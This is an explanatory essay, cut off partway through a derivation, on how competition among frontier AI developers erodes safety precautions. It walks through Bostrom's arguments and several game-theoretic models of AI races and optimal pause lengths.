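# Reducing competitive pressure before superintelligence: why it matters and what could bring it about

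## The goal and where it comes from

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many people who write about how to develop it safely hope that competition between developers will be weak when it arrives. They reason that the leading developer may need to slow down near the end of development, and will be reluctant to do so if it expects a rival to overtake it.

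The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described a case in which a team has a working AI system but needs another six months to design, install and test the method for keeping it under control. The team could not have built the method in advance because it depends on details of the finished system. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the team can do this work and still come first. But a rival only two months behind would have an equally capable system four months before the safety work was finished, and might not stop to do the same work. Bostrom added that if enough teams are near the front, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

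A careful team can press on with a system it does not know how to control, or it can work on learning to control it and perhaps leave the outcome to someone more reckless. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, had raised the same worry about keeping a powerful AI confined. A team that succeeds may only delay the danger, since other teams are probably close behind and may be less cautious.

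### Some terms

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. A developer's *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach its present capability. People usually give leads in months, but the number depends a lot on how capability is measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 standard tests, found that models anyone can download trailed the best models that their makers keep private by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten on tests with private ones. (The gap had been smallest around January 2025.) A leader's estimate of its own lead may therefore be uncertain by a factor of two.

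*Competitive pressure* is the loss that a developer or state expects if it goes slower or more carefully than its rivals. It depends on how likely the rivals are to overtake it and how bad that would be. A company with almost no lead might feel little pressure if it would be nearly as happy with a rival's success as with its own. Even a company that is far ahead might feel strong pressure if it wrongly thinks a rival is catching up.

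A *race* is a contest in which arriving first brings a large advantage and caution slows competitors down. The EA Forum's reference page *AI race* describes the extreme case as "winner-take-all", meaning that the first team gets all or most of the benefits. People can hurry without being in a race. The research group AI Impacts compared AI development to a hall full of people playing chess where all the prizes are for checkers. However much chess they play, the incentives don't make it a chess tournament. Similarly, the fact that many developers are building AI fast doesn't show that going fast is the best move for any of them, even selfishly. If it isn't, "we have to win the race" is a poor excuse for endangering other people or for giving up on persuading other developers to slow down.

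### Bostrom's case for collaboration

The best-known early statement of the argument is in chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom said that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another, even if there is no other project. He gave the example of the Allies, who he said would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one. He thought that how far competitors put speed ahead of safety depends on how close the race is, how many competitors there are, the relative importance of capability and luck, whether the teams are trying different approaches, and how much their aims overlap. It also depends on what competitors believe about these factors. He expected at least a mild race to superintelligence and thought a severe one was possible.

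Some of the damage Bostrom had in mind was violent. If two states are in a winner-take-all contest, the one behind has a motive to attack the leading project before losing, and the leader, anticipating this, has a motive to strike first. But he thought most of the expected harm would come from competitors dropping precautions to save time, which he illustrated with a small mathematical model. This is why he thought a race between companies could end almost as badly as one between armed states.

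If rivals collaborated instead, he expected five benefits:

- Developers would be in less of a hurry.
- They could invest more in safety.
- Violent conflict over the technology would be less likely.
- Projects would share ideas about how to control superintelligence, which they tend not to do in a climate of mistrust.
- More people would get a share of the gains if things went well.

Bostrom noted that the last of these doesn't follow automatically, since a small project led by an altruist might also share everything. He thought it more likely with many sponsors, because each would want a fair share.

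Collaboration could mean anything from two teams pooling their work, or two companies buying stakes in each other, to a joint project of many states. He cited CERN and the International Space Station as precedents for large joint projects, but said one for superintelligence would need far tighter security than either. Early on, nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, so a deal to share the results is in nearly everyone's interest. Later, the front-runner knows it is ahead and has less reason to sign. But early on it is also hard to get governments to negotiate over something most people don't take seriously, and a joint project might speed up the technology before anyone knows how to control it.

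In 2014, Bostrom proposed starting with a moral norm, which needs no formal agreement and doesn't accelerate anything. Under his common good principle, anyone who develops superintelligence should do it only for everyone's benefit, guided by moral ideals that most people hold in common. Individuals and organisations could adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and states could later write it into law and treaties. He regarded the vague wording as a starting point and wanted people to eventually turn it into verifiable requirements.

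*Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on the book, included an early objection from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that the simple race model fitted real AI development. He argued that safety and capability may not conflict, since customers may reward careful companies, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. He also thought that a secretive international project makes less sense if progress is slow and difficult, with no sudden jump. These points are fair for a lot of safety work, but they don't apply to the six-month case, where safety work delays the system without speeding up development in return. It is an open question how much of the work near the end will be like that.

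A commenter in the same discussion worried that everyone would support the common good principle before superintelligence exists, but that whoever got ahead would then decline to share. If so, the principle does little to calm a rival unless something makes the promise to share hard to break.

### The 2017 talk

Promises of this kind appear again in a talk Bostrom gave at the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI, held at Asilomar on 3–8 January 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford, linked the talk to recent papers by him and his co-authors on openness, technology races and policy aims.

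In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom started from openness, the free publication of code and research, which shrinks the leading developer's lead over its nearest follower. He guessed, with a question mark, that the lead might be a couple of years if developers shared little and a few months if they shared a lot. With complete openness it would be zero. This would make it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits for itself, which is an attraction. But he then listed three suppositions and wrote "doom" beside them: that safety takes significant extra work after the AI is complete, that safe systems at first perform worse than unsafe ones, and that some future technology lets any small competent group destroy the world.

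The closing slide, headed "What to do?", recommended openness for now and preparation for closer collaboration later. Leading groups that trust each other should coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. They should be able to hold back science and algorithms until it is safe to share them, and they should "credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence".

The last two recommendations depend on each other. Groups that stop publishing will pull further ahead, which gives them time for safety work but also gives everyone else more reason to fear what they will do with their lead. A believable promise to share is meant to ease that fear.

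Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar point, also in January 2017. Dafoe, a political scientist who worked with Bostrom, later quoted Hassabis on the need to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Hassabis expected avoiding this to be especially hard with national governments.

### What a desideratum is

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018; published as a book chapter in 2020) contains the most careful statement of the goal. It lists desiderata, which are properties worth wanting in the world, whatever policy produces them. For example, "few people drive drunk" is a desideratum that a policy such as a breath-test law might bring about.

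People disagree about what a good future looks like, so it's hard to see how anyone could write such a list without taking sides. Bostrom and colleagues started from people's existing values and asked which way the arrival of superintelligence should move them. In their formulation, someone who now gives an objective weight *X* should give it weight *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) under the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political and moral positions.

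One example is a hypothetical planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and slightly about animals. In a poor country, this planner permits factory farming. As the country gets richer, cheap meat matters less, and at some level of wealth the planner starts to discourage factory farming. A planner who cares a lot about animals does so sooner. Growth moves both planners in the same direction, even though they began with different values.

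The approach works only if such patterns exist. If superintelligence had a different and unrelated implication for each ideology, *f* would be just a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues also excluded patterns that nobody would want as a general rule. Suppose circumstances gave A and B each more reason to harm the other. "Attack each other more" would describe what each has reason to do, but giving both that advice would help neither. The advice "Hurry, before the others do" has much the same defect.

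The paper's "AI safety" desideratum has two parts. The first is techniques that make a superintelligent system behave as intended without too much cost, delay or loss of performance. The second is conditions, both while superintelligence emerges and in its early use, that encourage developers to use the best safety techniques available and to be generally cautious. Low competitive pressure is one such condition. According to the paper, developers in a race invest less in safety research, are less willing to wait for controls to be installed and tested, and can't spare the computing power that some controls need.

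A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, doubted that the same facts move people with different values in the same direction. The commenter argued that someone who thinks about material consumption and someone who thinks about dignity and relationships may respond to the same facts in largely unrelated ways. This seems right for questions about how to divide wealth, but the objection is much weaker for safety, because almost anything people want from the future is lost if the AI kills everyone.

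### Three aims that people run together

The same list of desiderata includes "speedy AI progress", so someone can want caution when superintelligence emerges and still want to get there soon. People who discuss AI races are often unclear about this and tend to treat three different aims as one.

One goal is slower progress for everyone, starting now, to give researchers, governments and the public more time to prepare. The strictest version is to stop altogether. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this position. It argues that developers understand their systems so poorly that it makes no difference how well-intentioned the winner of the race is.

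Another aim is the ability to slow down at the critical stage, when a developer has a system close to superintelligence but still has safety work to do. Bostrom now wants this, but not slower progress throughout, and his slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) summarised a working paper in which he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where delay is also dangerous.

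The remaining aim is less hostility between rivals, so that each minds less if another gets there first.

Any of these can exist without the others. A developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months even if it is hostile to its competitors. Two laboratories on excellent terms can publish everything they find and both work as fast as they can. Two governments that distrust each other can agree to a limit that each can check. The aims can also conflict. A slowdown that restricts the front-runner more than its followers can let them close the gap, so that the front-runner reaches the critical stage with less time to spare.

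The most direct reason to reduce competitive pressure is to make it possible to slow down at the critical stage. Less hostility between competitors helps with this because it makes coming second less harmful. Whether slower progress throughout development also helps depends on who slows down.

### The rivals in late 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, with Meta close behind. Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* described how they keep retaking the lead from one another while Chinese developers such as Z.ai narrow the gap with models that anyone can download. *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), a November survey of the leading models by the Arabic news site Elbadil, included China's DeepSeek alongside the American companies. The governments of the United States and China stand behind the companies. Axios' *Behind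 the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that China was second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. In September Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed his essay, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November.

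## How a race lowers safety: the basic model

The mathematical model in Bostrom's book comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that *AI & Society* published in 2016. The report examines how much safety a team gives up to finish first, and what changes that amount. Researchers have been extending the model ever since. Its mathematics is short enough to follow in full.

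### The set-up

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. This AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

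A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* = 0.5 it is half as bad. (Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer the disaster.)

The parameter *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions, which adds at most 1 to a team's score. If *µ* = 10, the gaps between teams are usually several points wide, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If *µ* = 0.5, a team with no ability and no precautions scores 0, while the most capable team possible scores −0.5 if it takes full precautions, and loses.

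### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Groups knew what people and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

If two teams with *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 1 both choose total safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team drops to *s* = 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 68% and its expected payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.9, or about 0.61. The other team has the same incentive, so total safety can't last.

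Teams stop cutting safety at an equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice. To find it, suppose all *n* teams have the same safety *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*, and one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. The expected gain is therefore *εes*/*µ*.
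- If the team was going to win anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

For the two hostile teams, *s* = 0.5/(1 × 2) = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.125, a quarter of what each could have expected if both had stayed safe. Neither team is stupid or malicious, and both would sign an agreement to be careful if each could trust the other to keep it.

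### When teams know more

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. The equilibrium becomes *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and a weak team seldom wins.

For the two hostile teams, the formula reduces to *s* = *x*/2. The strongest possible team, with *x* = 0.5, chooses 0.25, the same level every team chose when ignorant. Weaker teams choose less, so the chance of disaster rises to 83%. In general, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), as long as no team reaches total safety.

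Finally, suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety depends only on its advantage over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, the highest safety at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking (or total safety, if Δ is at least *e*).

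For example, if *e* = 1 and the capabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, the leader chooses *s* = 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. When *µ* = 0.5, the average gap between two random teams is one sixth, so the average risk is 83%. In general, the average risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *µ* is no more than *e*.

With *µ* = 0.5, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
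| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 83% | 78% | 92% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 92% | 83% |

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real AI developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk.

### Enmity, numbers and technology

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. When teams know nothing, *e* and *n* appear in the formula only as a product, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. The benefit can be much smaller when teams know their own strength. Halving enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 75% to 50% in the first row of the table, but only from 83% to 78% in the second.

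Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) showed that a promise by the winner to share its profits has the same effect as a lower *e*.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) pointed out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity in this sense can be high because the rivals are hostile or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race is dangerous. They presumed that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if the other country building one had been Britain. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to take big risks over the next fighter jet.

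Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is seldom weak. This is a weak argument for splitting teams up because, as Armstrong and colleagues remarked, the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

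*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different kind of model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total over more firms shifts more of it to speed, so having fewer competitors is safer in this model too. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make the outcome safer when there are few firms. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

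The remaining factor is the technology itself. Risk falls as *µ* rises, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do to raise *µ*, except steer research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little reward.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information about capabilities can raise the risk. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams that know only their own or everyone's. Which of those two kinds of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the circumstances.

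In the table, two teams with *e* = 0.5 face a lower risk when they know everything (67%) than when they know only their own strength (78%). But if *µ* = 2, the order reverses, and the risk is 23% when they know everything and 19% when they know only their own strength. (It is zero when they know nothing.) When capabilities are secret, a very risky win requires every team to be weak, since a single strong team would win and be careful. With *n* teams, the probability of this shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*<sup>*n*</sup> as *µ* grows. When capabilities are public, a very risky win requires only that the top two teams be close together, and the probability of that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/*µ*.

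All this assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. If two states have performance levels *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>)/(exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 in performance gives a 62% chance of winning at *m* = 5 and a 99% chance at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

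Luck makes states more careful, because dropping a precaution no longer guarantees a win. It also changes when public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the main numerical example, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6, and is safer below that. This is because a state that can see it is well behind has little reason to gamble, whereas one that only suspects it is behind may gamble anyway.

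Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles to their own 40. Knowing the real gap earlier might have prevented some of the build-up. The satellite race was close, and the public launch of Sputnik made it fiercer. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he made it a high priority after Sputnik, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

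These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. They show governments speeding up when they thought a rival was ahead, but reveal little about whether those governments dropped precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also admitted that decisiveness is hard to measure.

Their account of the atomic bomb gives more reason to worry about the end of a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing key results on fission. Once the Americans could predict fairly well when they would have a bomb, they spent far more on it. They went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it could ignite the atmosphere. If decisiveness rises this way as a technology nears completion, developers have the strongest incentive to cut corners when they most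 need to be careful.

The information in these models is only about who is ahead. In the 2013 model, a team already knows exactly how likely its own choices are to cause a disaster, so the result gives no reason to think it would be harmful for a team to learn that its system is more dangerous than it thought.

### Is safety only a cost?

Bostrom's book describes safety precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. Katja Grace, who ran the book's online reading group, pointed out in *Superintelligence 28* that this wording can't be quite right. If precautions only had drawbacks, nobody would take any, even without a race. But the winner benefits a lot from its own precautions, because it has to live in the resulting world.

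Safety in the 2013 model usually settles above zero because winning becomes less valuable as teams become more reckless, until further cuts to safety no longer benefit them. Safety falls to zero only when *µ* is close to 0, so that capability hardly matters. Bostrom wrote that a race may lead to minimal precautions, but Grace noted that in many models it would just lead to less safety than one would want.

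Brundage's objection that safety and capability may support each other is harder to answer, because a score of *c* − *s* means that every precaution slows a team down. The model can partly accommodate this objection. Every team will take the precautions that don't slow it down overall, whether or not it is racing, and *s* can stand for the rest. The overall risk is then lower than the formulas give, but teams still compete by cutting the precautions that do slow them down. A commenter on Brundage's remarks similarly argued that policy should focus on the cases where incentives don't already help. Brundage thought the model was useful mainly for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

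If precautions do slow teams down, an obvious remedy is to reduce how much they do so. In the 2013 model, this always lowers the risk. Halving the speed lost to each precaution is equivalent to doubling *µ*, which would cut the risk for the two hostile and ignorant teams from 75% to 50%.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the safety-performance tradeoff model developed by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a developer can achieve. A breakthrough in safety research makes a system of any given performance safer. Developers can then keep the same performance at lower risk, or build a more powerful system that they previously thought too dangerous. The second response is called risk compensation, and people do something similar when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets.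 It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but when AI developers compete, it can cancel all of it.

The exception is a developer that is already pushing performance about as far as it will go. It gains nothing by taking extra risk, so any improvement in safety reduces the danger. Small advances in safety research are therefore most certain to help when developers are careless, while only a large advance is sure to help if developers are already fairly careful. In some versions of the model total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation considered the assumptions behind that result restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice.

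### Dangerous losers and imitation

The 2013 model also simplifies by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. But several developers may test dangerous systems before one of them wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, the risk went up. Each state benefits less from its own caution if its rival can still cause a disaster. The loser also tends to be the less capable state, which has usually taken fewer precautions. Closely matched developers who are all running powerful systems therefore face more risk than the original formulas suggest.

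Teams in the 2013 model also calculate perfectly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced them with a simulated population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Pairs of developers race through a series of rounds towards a large prize. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some take precautions in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. A developer without precautions works *k* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained.

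Suppose the prize is near and much larger than any income along the way. Two developers who are both safe or both unsafe share it, but two unsafe developers get there *k* times sooner, so on average they earn *k*(1 − *p*) times as much per round as two safe ones. Both developers are therefore better off being safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which helps unsafe behaviour spread by imitation unless *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*k*).

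If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is above 78%, developers learn to take precautions without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better taking precautions, but they end up skipping them. This middle range grows as more developers join the race, until no level of risk leads them to take precautions on their own.

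When the prize is distant, steady income matters more and safe behaviour usually prevails. Han and colleagues thought regulators might sometimes want to encourage more risk-taking in that case.

When the risk of a setback is below 33%, skipping precautions counts as better for everyone, which only makes sense if a setback means something like a failed product. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' earnings. In some versions the developers share the damage, but no version includes harm to bystanders. No reasonable regulator would accept a 30% chance of killing everyone to get a technology 1.5 times as fast. The dilemma in the middle range doesn't depend on this measure of welfare, though. It suggests that the 2013 result doesn't require teams that calculate perfectly, and that caution is harder to sustain when developers believe the prize is close.

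### More than one move

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. The state that is behind may catch up by luck, and in each period both states decide whether to use the technology now or wait until they understand it better.

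In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a smaller gap is always at least as dangerous as a larger one. When states have time to wait, the effect of the gap depends on enmity. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compared this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and two who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might get caught. The runner most tempted to cheat is a little way behind and can't win otherwise. Enmity was the only factor with a consistent effect. Raising it either increased the risk or made no difference.

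When firms can respond to each other, information also has a use that it can't have in a single-move race, because a firm may be willing to stop if its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that this can limit how far a race goes, although faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), they found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities. The 2013 result is therefore a poor reason for developers to hide their progress from rivals if they hope to agree with them to slow down.

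## Why a leader needs time to spare, and how rivalry removes it

In the 2013 model, safety is a single number that each team picks at the start, but a careful leader near the end of development could also stop to finish its safety work or run a safer but weaker version of its system. Bostrom argued in his 2017 paper on openness that close competition removes both options.

His example of a team that needs six more months is a case of stopping. If developers could do all the safety work in advance, the size of their lead at the end would matter much less.

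Safety may also require a weaker system. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or one whose makers have to restrict its abilities. Unlike a six-month delay, this handicap lasts until someone finds a control method without it, and a rival that skips the method has the advantage until then. If the field became ten times more efficient every year, a hundredfold handicap would cancel a two-year lead. Bostrom thought that even if the handicap were permanent, a leader with enough time to spare could still manage by using that time to secure an international arrangement that prevents the launch of faster, less safe systems.

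### How long leads are, and how they shrink

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone can download trail the most capable models by three months on average. If the leader stopped for six months and a follower three months behind kept going, the follower would catch up halfway through and lead for the remaining three months. Even a ten-month lead, the longest estimate in *How far behind are open models?*, would shrink to four months after the same pause.

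These figures probably overstate how much time the leader has to spare. Its nearest rival is usually another company with a proprietary model, and those companies keep overtaking one another. The figures also cover only released models. Companies have stronger systems in-house, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap between the most advanced systems is, and a company can't be sure how strong its rivals' systems are.

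A leader considering a pause needs to know how long the follower would take to catch up. Test scores show how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catching up often takes less time than that, because followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's work.

One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce them from scratch. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer can prevent it by not releasing a new system, but then it gives up the revenue. Even an unreleased model can be stolen, or the methods behind it leaked. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the lead is gone as soon as the thief has enough computers to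 run it. A leaked method shortens the lead by less, since the follower still has to put it into practice. Bostrom noted that employees and interns also carry ideas between companies, but that copying takes time and effort, so whoever has an idea first usually keeps some advantage even if the idea is public.

While a leader pauses, its followers continue their own research and absorb what the leader did before it stopped. RAND, an American policy research organisation, described two views of how this ends. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until early leads in AI wear away, as they have with other technologies, and the only question is how fast. In the second, AI could be different enough for a leader to stay ahead permanently. A leader that holds the first view has reason to think it will lose its position if it pauses, and one that holds the second has more to lose because its lead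 could be permanent.

### How long a pause should be

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked how long to wait if someone could set the launch date without worrying about rivals. He counted only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposed that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which means a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

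The answer is much less extreme if waiting is possible. In the model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if safety work lowers the risk enough to make up for those deaths. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year and miss a future they had an 80% chance of getting, which is a loss of about 2%. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is only eight months. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.3 years, because little risk is left to remove after that.

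The death rate in this calculation is too high for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies that about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the rate in the calculation. With the lower rate, the same reasoning supports longer waits.

Bostrom then split the wait into the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) is ready, and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He assumed that safety research goes at a moderate pace at first, because researchers don't yet have the AGI system itself. Once they have it, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He supposed that progress would then be very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, moderate again for several years and finally very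 slow.

Under these assumptions, it is often best to pause for between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios it is also best to speed up beforehand, to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom summarised this as being swift to harbour and slow to berth. This advice depends on safety work going unusually well once the system exists. Bostrom gave plausible reasons to expect that, but no measurements. If researchers could learn nearly as much from earlier systems, there would be less reason to hurry towards the last one.

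In another version of the model, nobody knows the risk at the start, but tests give evidence about it. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best launch date then depends on the results, and the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom pointed out that tests are much less useful if the people in charge can't act on the results. A developer with a rival two months behind may be unable to delay its launch, even if its system keeps failing.

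Bostrom expected the length of the final pause to be easier to influence than the date AGI arrives, because that date depends largely on investment, which intense competition now drives. But competition also affects the pause, and many of the pauses he recommended are longer than the leads developers seem to have. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Someone who cares about future generations as well as existing people would accept much longer delays, but he left that case for later work.

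### Gan's model: compute, capability and danger

If no developer has enough of a lead to pause, developers could still slow down together. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to compare how fast three developers go when they race with how fast they would go under a common pace rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

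At full speed, each developer uses 45% of its computing power, or compute, to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the speed of progress. But AI systems also help with the research, and by the end of the period they make it ten times as fast for the same compute. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half takes three.

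The danger at any moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *F* is capability, and *h*(*F*) is the danger of simply having a system that capable, which builds up month by month. The term with *k*(*F*) is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. This danger builds up with each step in capability, however long the step takes. *S* is safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by 0.36.

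A slower developer therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge but spends longer there. If safety research taught developers nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. At the learning rate he uses, the benefit of the extra knowledge is much greater than the harm from the longer exposure.

### How much a developer delays by slowing

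The effect of cutting research on the arrival date is easy to calculate. Getting from the start to the end of the period takes a fixed total amount of research. Because quadrupling compute only doubles the speed, a developer's research capacity doubles every year, not every six months. By month *T*, a developer that gives a share *x* of its compute to research has done an amount proportional to √*x* × (2<sup>*T*/12</sup> − 1). This has to equal the amount that a developer at full speed does in 18 months:

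√*x* × (2<sup>*T*/12</sup> − 1) = √0.5 × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1) = 1.293

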